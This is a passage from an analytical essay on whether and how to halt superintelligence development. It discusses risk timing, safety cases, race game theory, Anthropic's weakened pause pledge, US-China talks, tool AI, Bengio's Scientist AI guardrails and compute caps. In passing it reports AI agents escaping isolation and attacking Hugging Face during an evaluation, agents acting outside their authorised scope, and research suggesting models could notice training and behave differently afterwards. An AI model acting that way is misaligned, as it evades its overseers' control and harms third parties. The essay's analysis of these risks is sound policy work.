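| All 60 million | 0.73 percentage points | 6 in 10 billion |
| 6 million | 0.073 percentage points | 6 in 100 billion |
| 600,000 | 0.0073 percentage points | 6 in a trillion |

How long to wait depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose it starts at 10% and safety research removes 20% of the remaining risk each year. The first year of delay then cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, the fifth year by 0.8, and the sixth by less than 0.7. People now alive gain from waiting five years even if AI would prevent every death, and from waiting fifteen if it would prevent only a tenth of deaths. If we count future people as Kent suggests, the best delay is nearly eighty years.

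The top row of the table is very generous to AI. New drugs would still need trials and factories, and AI would not immediately end wars or car crashes. AI also shouldn't get credit for preventing deaths that ordinary medicine would have prevented anyway. Unless AI greatly extends life, most of the people it saved would be old and would gain only a few years, whereas extinction would take decades from the average person. On the other hand, a delay would not reduce the risk if nobody used it to make AI safer, and then even a small loss of life from waiting would be too much.

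In his opening note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, and that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. One commenter on the forum LessWrong still expected people to quote the paper as a reason for acceleration, although the commenter thought it had "close to zero relevance for policy". That seems too harsh, since governments do give most weight to people who are already alive. But the result depends so heavily on leaving out future generations that anyone who cites it should say so.

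The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an earlier essay, Häggström (2025) imagined a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Anyone sane would refuse. But the taxi passengers lose almost nothing by waiting, while Bostrom's patient may die, so each comparison assumes an answer to the question in dispute. The surgery comparison also fits each person, who will certainly die, better than it fits humanity, which has no fatal illness. And a surgeon needs the patient's consent, which humanity has not given.

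In many of the models in Bostrom's paper, developers should move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Researchers could then study the system they are worried about, which would answer Amodei's complaint about the pause proposed in 2023. But a pause before deployment helps only if the company can contain the system in the meantime, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before any release.

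*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept even higher risks. The heads of an AI company may gain wealth and fame if they succeed, and lose no more than anyone else if they fail. That is a good reason for someone else to set the limit on risk, even if Bostrom is right that the limit should not be zero.

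### Safety cases and numerical limits

Developers may build AGI while its safety is still in question if critics have to prove that it is dangerous, but not if developers must first prove that it is safe. Researchers' estimates of the probability of danger range from 0% to almost 100%, so the burden of proof may matter more than any of the arguments about the danger. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that AI is less regulated than sandwiches, and that New Yorkers don't have to worry about salmonella every time they go to a restaurant because the city has food inspectors.

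Developers in other industries usually meet this burden with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to build or use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones that people can check. A company might claim that its model cannot leave its isolated servers, that staff would notice within minutes if it tried, and that they could then shut it down. Each claim would need its own evidence, and reviewers would look for ways all three might fail together.

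A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood their system. Barrett and colleagues warn that this may no longer be true, because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to generate documents that seem coherent without reflecting anyone's understanding. They propose that whoever approves a system should also have to show that they understand it, for example by explaining the case, predicting what the system will do and stating what they don't understand. They add that frontier AI developers do not give customers safety cases to build on.

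A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough, not that it is certain to be safe. This answers the common objection that the burden of proof amounts to a ban because nobody can prove a new technology completely safe. Russell wants governments to define "safe enough" with a numerical limit on risk, as they do for nuclear plants, and to make developers show that their systems meet it. Engels and colleagues report that the United States requires reactors to have a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year and aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour.

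The reactor limit would be very strict if it were scaled up to extinction. If each case of core damage killed 1,000 people, the limit would allow 0.1 expected deaths a year. For an extinction that killed 8.2 billion people, the same number of expected deaths would mean a yearly risk of about one in 80 billion. Hubinger's 10% per decade is about 1% a year, roughly 800 million times higher. Bostrom could reply that people have other sources of electricity but no other cure for ageing, so they should accept more risk from superintelligence than from a reactor. A regulator who agreed might set the limit much higher, but would have to defend the choice in public.

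Testing alone could not show that a system met such a limit. After *n* trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million realistic trials without a failure, and nobody can run even one trial in which a superintelligence is free to take over. Ord and colleagues' reasoning implies that people should also distrust any developer who claimed a risk of one in 80 billion, because the chance of a flaw in the developer's argument would be far larger.

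Nuclear regulators partly avoid this difficulty by limiting the likelihood of core damage, which can happen without killing anyone and which engineers can estimate from failures of pumps and valves. AI regulators could similarly limit how often agents break out of a test environment or act outside their authorised scope. Companies recorded several such incidents in 2026, so they already have some data for estimating the rate. A high rate would be reason enough to refuse permission to build a far more capable system, though a low one would not prove that system safe.

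## If one side stops, will another go on?

The most common objection to a pause is that a rival, usually China, would go ahead anyway. A regulator can refuse a company permission to build a more capable system, but it has no power over companies in other countries.

The objection that a rival will go on is strong, and even people who fear superintelligence can hold it. A halt binds only the developers who obey it, who are probably the most careful, so the least careful would set the pace. Superintelligence would then arrive a little later and with weaker safeguards, and the country that stopped would have given up much of the power it might have used to bargain or defend itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage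 to China". The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

President Trump made the same argument on *60 Minutes* in November 2026. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he said, as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He said he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position". In September he had called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax", and CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported his view that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that when his *60 Minutes* interviewer, Ross Douthat, reminded him that industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at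 10%, Trump answered that China would have it anyway, and that the risk was less real than people claim and could be managed.

Trump makes two claims, that China will not stop and that the danger is small. The first is an objection to stopping alone, which most of those calling for a pause do not propose. The 2023 letter called for every key developer to pause, and Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt. The objection applies to these proposals only if countries would not agree to a joint halt or would not keep to it.

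### Two kinds of race

People who expect a joint halt to fail often call the race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Aguirre objects that they assume a state can control the AGI it develops, and that if it can't, winning the race may be a disaster for that state too.

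Suppose that a joint halt is worth 3 to each of two countries. A country that races alone gains 10 if all goes well and loses 100 if people lose control. If the chance of losing control is *p*, racing alone is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

This is more than 3 only if *p* is below 7/110, or about 6%. Above that, a country that expects its rival to keep a halt has no reason to break it. Above 10/110, or about 9%, racing alone is worth less than zero, even though the country is certain to finish first.

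To see what happens when the rival races, suppose also that a country loses 5 if its rival wins and keeps control, and that two racing countries are equally likely to win. If either country loses control, both lose 100. The table gives the expected value to one country, assuming that the risk of losing control is the same whether one country races or both do.

| The country's choice | Risk 1%, rival halts | Risk 1%, rival races | Risk 10%, rival halts | Risk 10%, rival races |
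|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 3 | −5.95 | 3 | −14.5 |
| Race | 8.9 | 1.48 | −1 | −7.75 |

At 1% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1.48 each, instead of the 3 each would get if both halted. At 10% it becomes a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to halt if the other halts and to race if the other races. A joint halt is stable once each country believes the other will halt, but a race is also stable, even if both expect it to end badly.

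At a 10% risk, a country whose rival is racing still does better by racing too, because halting alone leaves it exposed to the rival's accidents. This changes if a second racer makes the race more dangerous, for example because both countries then cut back on testing. If the second racer raises the risk from 10% to 20%, racing is worth −18 and halting −14.5, so the country does better to halt even if its rival doesn't. The race objection is therefore weakest when competition causes much of the danger.

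The numbers are invented, and the 6% threshold depends on them. If losing control meant a loss of 1,000, the threshold would be 0.7%, and if the prize were 50 and the loss still 100, it would be 31%. But with any such numbers, a country that thinks the danger is above the threshold will want a halt for selfish reasons.

### Different beliefs and hidden work

Countries act on their own estimates of the risk, and those may differ. Suppose one country thinks a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 2%. For the second, racing alone is worth 7.8, so it will break any halt it can break safely. The first expects this and joins the race, because by its own estimate joining is worth −18 and staying out −24. To prevent the race, someone would have to persuade the second country that the risk is above 6%, and making the first more worried would achieve nothing.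 Trump's answer to Douthat suggests that he would be hard to persuade. If many countries could build superintelligence, the least worried of them might be enough to start a race.

Even countries that agree about the danger may be unable to tell whether a rival has stopped. At a risk of 10%, a country gains 4 by halting if its rival also halts, and loses 6.75 if the rival secretly races. It should therefore halt only if it is at least 63% confident that the rival will halt too. At a risk of 20%, the required confidence falls to 29%, because racing alone is much less attractive. Greater fear of the danger can partly make up for a lack of trust, and inspections could increase trust.

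Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, whose model Roussel and colleagues build on, found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make catastrophe more likely, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to skimp on safety. Inspectors would therefore do best to show that a rival has stopped without revealing how far it got.

### A model of a moratorium between two states

Roussel and colleagues argue in a May 2026 preprint that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. The seven authors include Aguirre and Risto Uuk, who both work at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from people who already wanted a prohibition. But anyone can check the mathematics, which is all in an appendix.

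In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses and still wins does so safely. A safe win is worth 1. Coming second to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. Losing control costs both states C, so a C of 5 means that it is five times as bad as a safe win is good. If both states choose the same policy, the leading one wins with probability

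P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead and σ is the amount of uncertainty in the race. Racing against a state that pauses improves the odds. If two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, the one that races wins 82% of the time.

For each state the model gives two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, it pays to pause if the rival pauses. Above the higher one, it pays to pause even if the rival races. For equally capable states, with B = 0.15/σ, they are:

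- Lower threshold: (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × ½ − 1
- Higher threshold: (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × ½ − 1

These formulas give the following values:

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Pausing pays if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pausing pays even if the rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the two thresholds, in what they call Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Above the higher threshold, in Safe Harmony, both states pause. On this scale, the worked example with a loss of 100 has a C of about 6.3, which puts it in the Trust range in the first row.

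A fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same policy, with W and σ as in the first row. The leader then does better by pausing for any C above about 1.4, even if the other state races. The state behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, since it has a real chance of winning only if the leader is cautious. Between those values, the leader pauses and its rival does not, as people who raise the race objection predict, but the leader still prefers to pause.

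Trump says that the United States is "leading number one", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China's effort to build its own chips is "probably many years behind", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If they are right, the United States could be more cautious and still keep part of its lead. A lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equal lead in AI, but the administration can't easily claim both that China is years behind and that a few months' delay would be ruinous.

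The model favors pausing in one respect, because it assumes that even when both states pause, one eventually wins without any risk. Its "moratorium" is thus closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to the prohibition the Statement on Superintelligence asks for. Nobody knows how to make superintelligence perfectly safe, however long they take.

A second problem is that one number determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gains. The model therefore cannot represent someone like Trump, who thinks racing is a great advantage and not very dangerous. If racing kept its full speed advantage but the risk fell from 15% to 1%, the lower threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6 to about 38. Extinction might well be more than 38 times as bad as supremacy is good, but a leader who thinks in terms of a lost war or a damaged economy would race.

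Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite expert statements, polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year. This evidence looked weaker at the end of 2026, because the United States had rescinded the order and had a president who played down the risk. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, and that a model with more than two countries would probably leave less room for a moratorium. They also note that a party facing an election every four years may not act in its country's long-term interest.

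### Aguirre's four endings

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that once a race to self-improving AI has begun, it can end in only four ways:

1. An agreement or outside force stops it.
2. One party develops strong AGI and then stops the others.
3. The racers destroy one another's capacity to race.
4. Several of them reach superintelligence at roughly the same time.

He thinks the second ending would be very hard to bring about, because the others will soon catch up unless the winner stops them. Stopping them by military means would be war, and cyberattacks would escalate into war. He calls the idea that an AGI might persuade them to stop "magical thinking", and he also dismisses the idea of buying them out. Rival powers would also see the breakthrough coming. They might begin by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories, and since each side would think its existence was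 at stake, this could lead to the third ending. In the fourth, the racers either lose control to their AI or keep control and confront one another with enormously powerful weapons. Aguirre concludes that a race nobody stops will end in catastrophic conflict or in a victory for AI itself.

The list leaves out several possibilities. AGI might prove much harder than companies expect, so that investors give up before anyone succeeds. A single leader could lose control of its system while its rivals were still far behind, which would be as bad as the fourth ending. Countries might slow down without stopping, as Amodei proposes.

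The most important ending that Aguirre omits is a lasting stand-off. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did, and it neither used that lead to stop the Soviet programme nor suffered an attack because of it. The two countries then deterred each other for decades, with some frightening near misses. Several powers with AGI that they could control might do the same. Aguirre would presumably reply that they could not control it for long, so his case for only four endings depends on his argument about control.

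He himself draws a more hopeful lesson from the Cold War. Near its end, he writes, both superpowers realised that even an attack that met no retaliation would be disastrous for the attacker, because smoke from burning cities would block out the sun and cause a nuclear winter. They were in a "suicide race" that neither could win, and large arms reductions followed. The two governments didn't need goodwill to make these cuts, only the belief that victory would be disastrous too. Aguirre similarly points out that an uncontrolled AI would take power from the Chinese Communist Party as surely as from the US government.

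The comparison has limits. The threat of retaliation gave both sides a reason for caution long before anyone studied nuclear winter, and both kept thousands of warheads after the reductions. They also knew what their weapons did, because they had tested them and two had destroyed cities. Nobody has tested a superintelligence, so a government that wants to believe it can win can believe it much more easily.

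### Companies that cannot stop alone

Tegmark argues that the heads of AI companies are trapped in the same way. He says a company that stopped alone would lose to its competitors, so someone outside the companies has to stop them all at once. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have expressed a similar view, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This view gives executives an excuse to carry on, and Aguirre complained in 2025 that AI companies fought "tooth-and-nail" against substantial regulation. Executives who really are trapped should welcome rules that bind everyone. Amodei, at least, has since proposed such a law.

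The best-documented case of competition weakening a promise comes from Anthropic. Its original policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. It said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, and blamed "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

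Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
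- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their level of safety.

This is a sensible strategy for a trust dilemma, because it rewards caution in others. But a pause would matter most if two companies were level and neither could show that its model was safe, and in that situation both could adopt this policy and neither would have to stop. The policy also requires clear or strong evidence before Anthropic must wait, so Anthropic may go ahead when it is unsure about its rivals. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has an appendix on competitors.

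In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the new version as "basically giving up on hard commitments", which seems a fair description of the text. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its promise in anticipation of a race to the bottom. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their work without waiting for the other. Companies can evidently stop alone for a few weeks after an alarming accident. A year-long pause would set them back far more, and none has tried one, so Tegmark's claim is plausible for the long halts he wants.

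### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 24 September 2026, just before Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments nevertheless announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe talks on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

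Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the meeting, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

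None of this limits how capable an AI system either country may build. Xi's words are closer than Trump's to what the scientists want, but he gives up little by saying them. A country that is behind gains from any caution by the country ahead, so it might well praise restraint without intending to practise it. The United States has also continued to compete. On 16 November its Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough from the summit.

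The exchange of testing methods may matter more than the summit's warmer language. A joint halt requires both governments to believe that the danger is serious and that the other side will stop. Talks between presidents can build trust, but they do little to convince a leader who thinks the danger is small. If American and Chinese laboratories ran the same tests and told each other about their accidents, their estimates of the risk might move closer together. But they might both conclude that the risk is low, which would give each side a reason to race.

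## Tools instead of AGI: can the benefits be had without it?

A government will accept a halt more readily if its country can get most of AGI's benefits another way. Several of the scientists who oppose AGI think this is possible. Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead. Bengio rejects the idea that people need autonomous agents to benefit from AI, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

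If tools can provide many of AGI's benefits, delaying AGI also does less harm. Suppose tools alone could prevent nine tenths of the deaths that AGI would prevent. A year's delay would then lead to a tenth as many deaths as it would without those tools, so a reduction in extinction risk one tenth as large would justify it.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre takes the letters in AGI to stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In 2025 he wrote that only people combined high levels of all three, and that software with the same combination could replace them wholesale.

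He worries least about systems with one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions acts alone and AlphaGo beats everyone at Go, but neither does anything else. Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and would take hard work to manage. He wants governments to forbid systems with all three. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw can injure its owner but, unlike the tiger, it isn't inherently unsafe. Even so, he describes tools only as "probably, in principle" manageable.

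Four kinds of system show how the test works:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | None | Very low | Superhuman at one task |
| Self-driving car | High on the road | Low, with exceptions | Roughly that of a competent driver |
| Chatbot that only answers | Low | High | Expert in many fields, weak in others |
| 2026 agent that works unattended for hours | High | High | Expert at some tasks, unreliable at others |

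Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, is clearly a tool. By Aguirre's figures, it used about one hundred-thousandth as much training compute as GPT-4.

Self-driving cars are harder to classify because making them safer also makes them more general. Driving is nominally a narrow task, but Aguirre notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough. For example, it may have to understand a police officer who waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road.

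A chatbot lacks autonomy mainly because nobody has connected it to anything. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. Part of the reason is that reducing a chatbot's mistakes also makes it a better agent, even if fewer mistakes are the developer's only aim. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 12% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82%.

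Anthropic's automated safety researchers are an example of AI agents in 2026. They used a general model and worked with considerable autonomy for up to 48 hours at a time. Whether they came close to AGI depends on which tasks count, since such models outperform experts at some and fail at others. A regulator would have to choose the tests and the pass marks. The same model can also answer questions in a chat window, so a regulator could not classify it without knowing what its users had connected it to.

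The test also misses some dangers. An expert system for virology could be narrow and passive and still help someone make a weapon, so Aguirre would regulate it more strictly.

For work that needs breadth, Aguirre suggests combining several limited components in a way that people can follow. A hospital might use one program to read scans and another to search the medical literature, while a doctor decides on the treatment. If the programs could order the treatment too, the result would be much closer to an agent. Aguirre therefore wants people to make the important decisions, and wants developers to guarantee limits on whatever the system does alone. To give such a guarantee, developers would state a probability of failure and justify it, ideally with a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs,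 but nobody can yet do this for a large neural network.

### A scientist without goals

Bengio's alternative is more ambitious, because it could be both general and superhuman. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. They argue that an AI needs all three to become dangerous in the way they fear. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities.

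It has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories about what caused its observations. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data and to shorter ones, and each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight. The inference machine then averages over the theories to estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is true.

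For example, suppose two theories explain a chemical plant's records equally well, but one takes three more bits to state. The longer theory gets an eighth of the shorter one's weight, so their shares are 1/9 and 8/9. The shorter theory gives a 1% chance that opening a certain valve will cause an explosion, and the longer one gives 60%. The inference machine answers

8/9 × 1% + 1/9 × 60% ≈ 7.6%

A system that trusted only the likelier theory would answer 1%.

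This caution matters for the proposed use of Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. If an agent is about to open the valve, the Scientist AI considers the plausible interpretations of the plant's safety rules and estimates the chance that opening it would violate at least one. If the operators had set a 5% limit, it would block the action, while the overconfident system would allow it.

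Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to keep their AI system from developing goals. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after it answers a question affects its training. Otherwise, if it were rewarded for accuracy over many years, it might learn to make the world more predictable. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next. When a forecast could influence the event, as with an election, users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

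The system also treats human writing as evidence to explain. If someone writes on a web page that a drug is harmless, the system learns that someone wrote this and separately estimates whether it is true. A language model trained to imitate the page may pick up its author's errors or learn to lie.

In 2025 much of this was a plan, and researchers had tried the proposed methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than frontier models. For the near term, Bengio and colleagues suggested adapting existing language models as guardrails, although those models learn partly by imitating people.

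### What LawZero has published

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that develops the Scientist AI. It began with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. By 2026 LawZero had about 25 researchers and wanted around 70 by the end of the year. In January Bengio said he was now very convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals, as Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported.

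LawZero's main argument for this came out in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely training is to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm even with a guardrail in place. They derive an upper limit:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If a network's weights were set at random many times and the resulting predictors were grouped by the size of their errors, R would be the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

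The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the safety case depends on whether both are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because a serious disaster would require many false answers that support one another, and random errors rarely do. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Both arguments are plausible, but neither measures C or R. Researchers would struggle to measure R among accurate predictors, because random weights almost never produce an accurate one. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that their formal requirement on training is hard to verify by observing a system's behavior.

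The argument does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, mistakes caused by too little data, or several predictors working together. So far, it also has only a list of requirements for separating facts from claims, not a finished method.

LawZero also lists a paper in which researchers disturbed a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They blanked out some activations or added random noise at one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion weights could easily identify it, often without a single error. Engineers sometimes blank out activations during training, so a model might use this ability to notice that it is being trained, and then behave differently once training was over.

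In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the Scientist AI at scale. The design is still unproven at the size of a frontier model.

### How a tool becomes an agent

Turning a question-answerer into an agent takes little work. A programmer asks it which step is most likely to achieve some goal, has a script carry out that step, adds the result to the next question, and repeats. The combined system has a goal even though the question-answerer may have none. Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion themselves and warn that someone could do it by accident.

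An agent built this way has the advantage that its operator typed in the goal, whereas a company that trains an agent through rewards may not know what goal the agent has learned. But an operator can type in a terrible goal, and even a harmless one may lead to plans that include gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the Scientist AI to refuse dangerous requests. That could work while the developer controls access, but Aguirre assumes that people will remove whatever guardrails they can from a widely available model. Bengio's team accepts that technical measures won't be enough and that governments will need laws and treaties. Those laws would have to cover what people connect to a model as well as how companies train it.

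### Why companies prefer agents

Tools also take up their users' time. If an office worker has to approve 20 steps and spends three minutes on each, she loses an hour that an agent needing no approval would save her. Infobae reports that Bengio thinks most leading laboratories are still betting on autonomous agents because they want quick profits and lower costs.

Bengio proposes, in part, letting companies have their agents but adding a guardrail. In 2025 BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* said LawZero's purpose was to build guardrails for agents. But Bengio says a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so someone would have to spend as much on training it as companies spend on frontier models. If checking an action takes as much compute as proposing it, a company with a guardrail also pays twice as much to run its agent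 as a competitor without one.

A good guardrail would also make agents easier to sell, so companies would probably give them more to do. Bengio does not treat his design as a substitute for restraint, and he wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

### Can a system without goals do research?

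MIRI doubts that a system can finish a long project without something like a goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that a good experiment can be chosen by calculating probabilities. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If both give a 50% chance of a positive result, the experiment cannot distinguish them. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the experiment is expected to supply about 0.71 of the one bit needed to settle the question. The Scientist AI would favour experiments like this, people would carry them out, and the results would go into its data.

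This works for a single experiment, but research often requires steps that reveal nothing on their own. Astronomers may spend ten years building a telescope before they learn anything from it. A system that ranked experiments only by what each would reveal would never suggest the telescope. One that searched for the best ten-year programme would be planning towards a distant aim, even if the aim was only knowledge. Bengio and colleagues see a related danger, that a system asked to find informative experiments might propose tampering with the source of the information. They would exclude such plans and leave the experiments to people, who can also supply the long-term aim. That would keep the system a tool, though it would slow research.

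### Where recent results came from

Narrow AI systems, which cannot do anything outside their field, have done a great deal for science. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI forecasting model alongside its physics-based one.

In mathematics, general systems have produced the most striking results. In July 2025, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They worked without human help, but they only read questions and wrote answers, so Aguirre could still count them as tools. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is closer to his idea of combining components. A general language model proposes programs, ordinary software scores them,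 and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

The 2026 results involved more autonomy. A mathematician chose the approach for the claimed Riemann proof, but Claude, a general model, did much of the work. Anthropic's automated safety researchers worked largely unattended.

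These results weaken the claim that narrow tools are enough, at least in mathematics and AI research, but they do not show that the work required AGI, or even an agent. Companies put most of their effort into general agents, so these will produce many of the discoveries whether or not a tool could have made them. Nobody has spent comparable sums on a Scientist AI to find out whether it could make the same discoveries.

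In both 2026 cases, a computer could also check or score the work, and the task gave the AI no reason to send emails, spend money or enter other people's computers. Bengio's division of agency is more useful here than Aguirre's because it separates working towards a goal from having many ways to affect the world. A laboratory might let a general system work on a proof for a week inside an isolated computer and take out only the finished proof. But the isolation would have to hold, and it did not when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

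The case for tools is stronger in medicine, where people hope for the most from AI. Aguirre would have biologists and chemists do the research with powerful software, and he admits that cures would take longer to arrive. How much longer depends on what holds medicine back. If researchers lack ideas, AGI might save decades. If they already have more promising drugs than they can test, AGI would mostly add to the number waiting for clinical trials.

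## How a halt could be enforced: compute limits and treaties

A country that gave up AGI in favor of AI tools would want evidence that nobody else was building AGI. Inspectors would struggle to get this evidence by searching for dangerous software, because software is easy to copy and send across borders. The most detailed proposals therefore focus on chips. Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to make. Compute is also easy to count. An auditor who knows how many chips a company ran, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the most training they could have done.

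Few companies make these chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch them. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think governments could monitor this supply chain, though they note that China is building its own.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

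### Aguirre's two caps

In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes two hard limits:

- No more than 10²⁷ FLOP may go into any output of an AI model, including the compute used to train it.
- No AI system may run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s.

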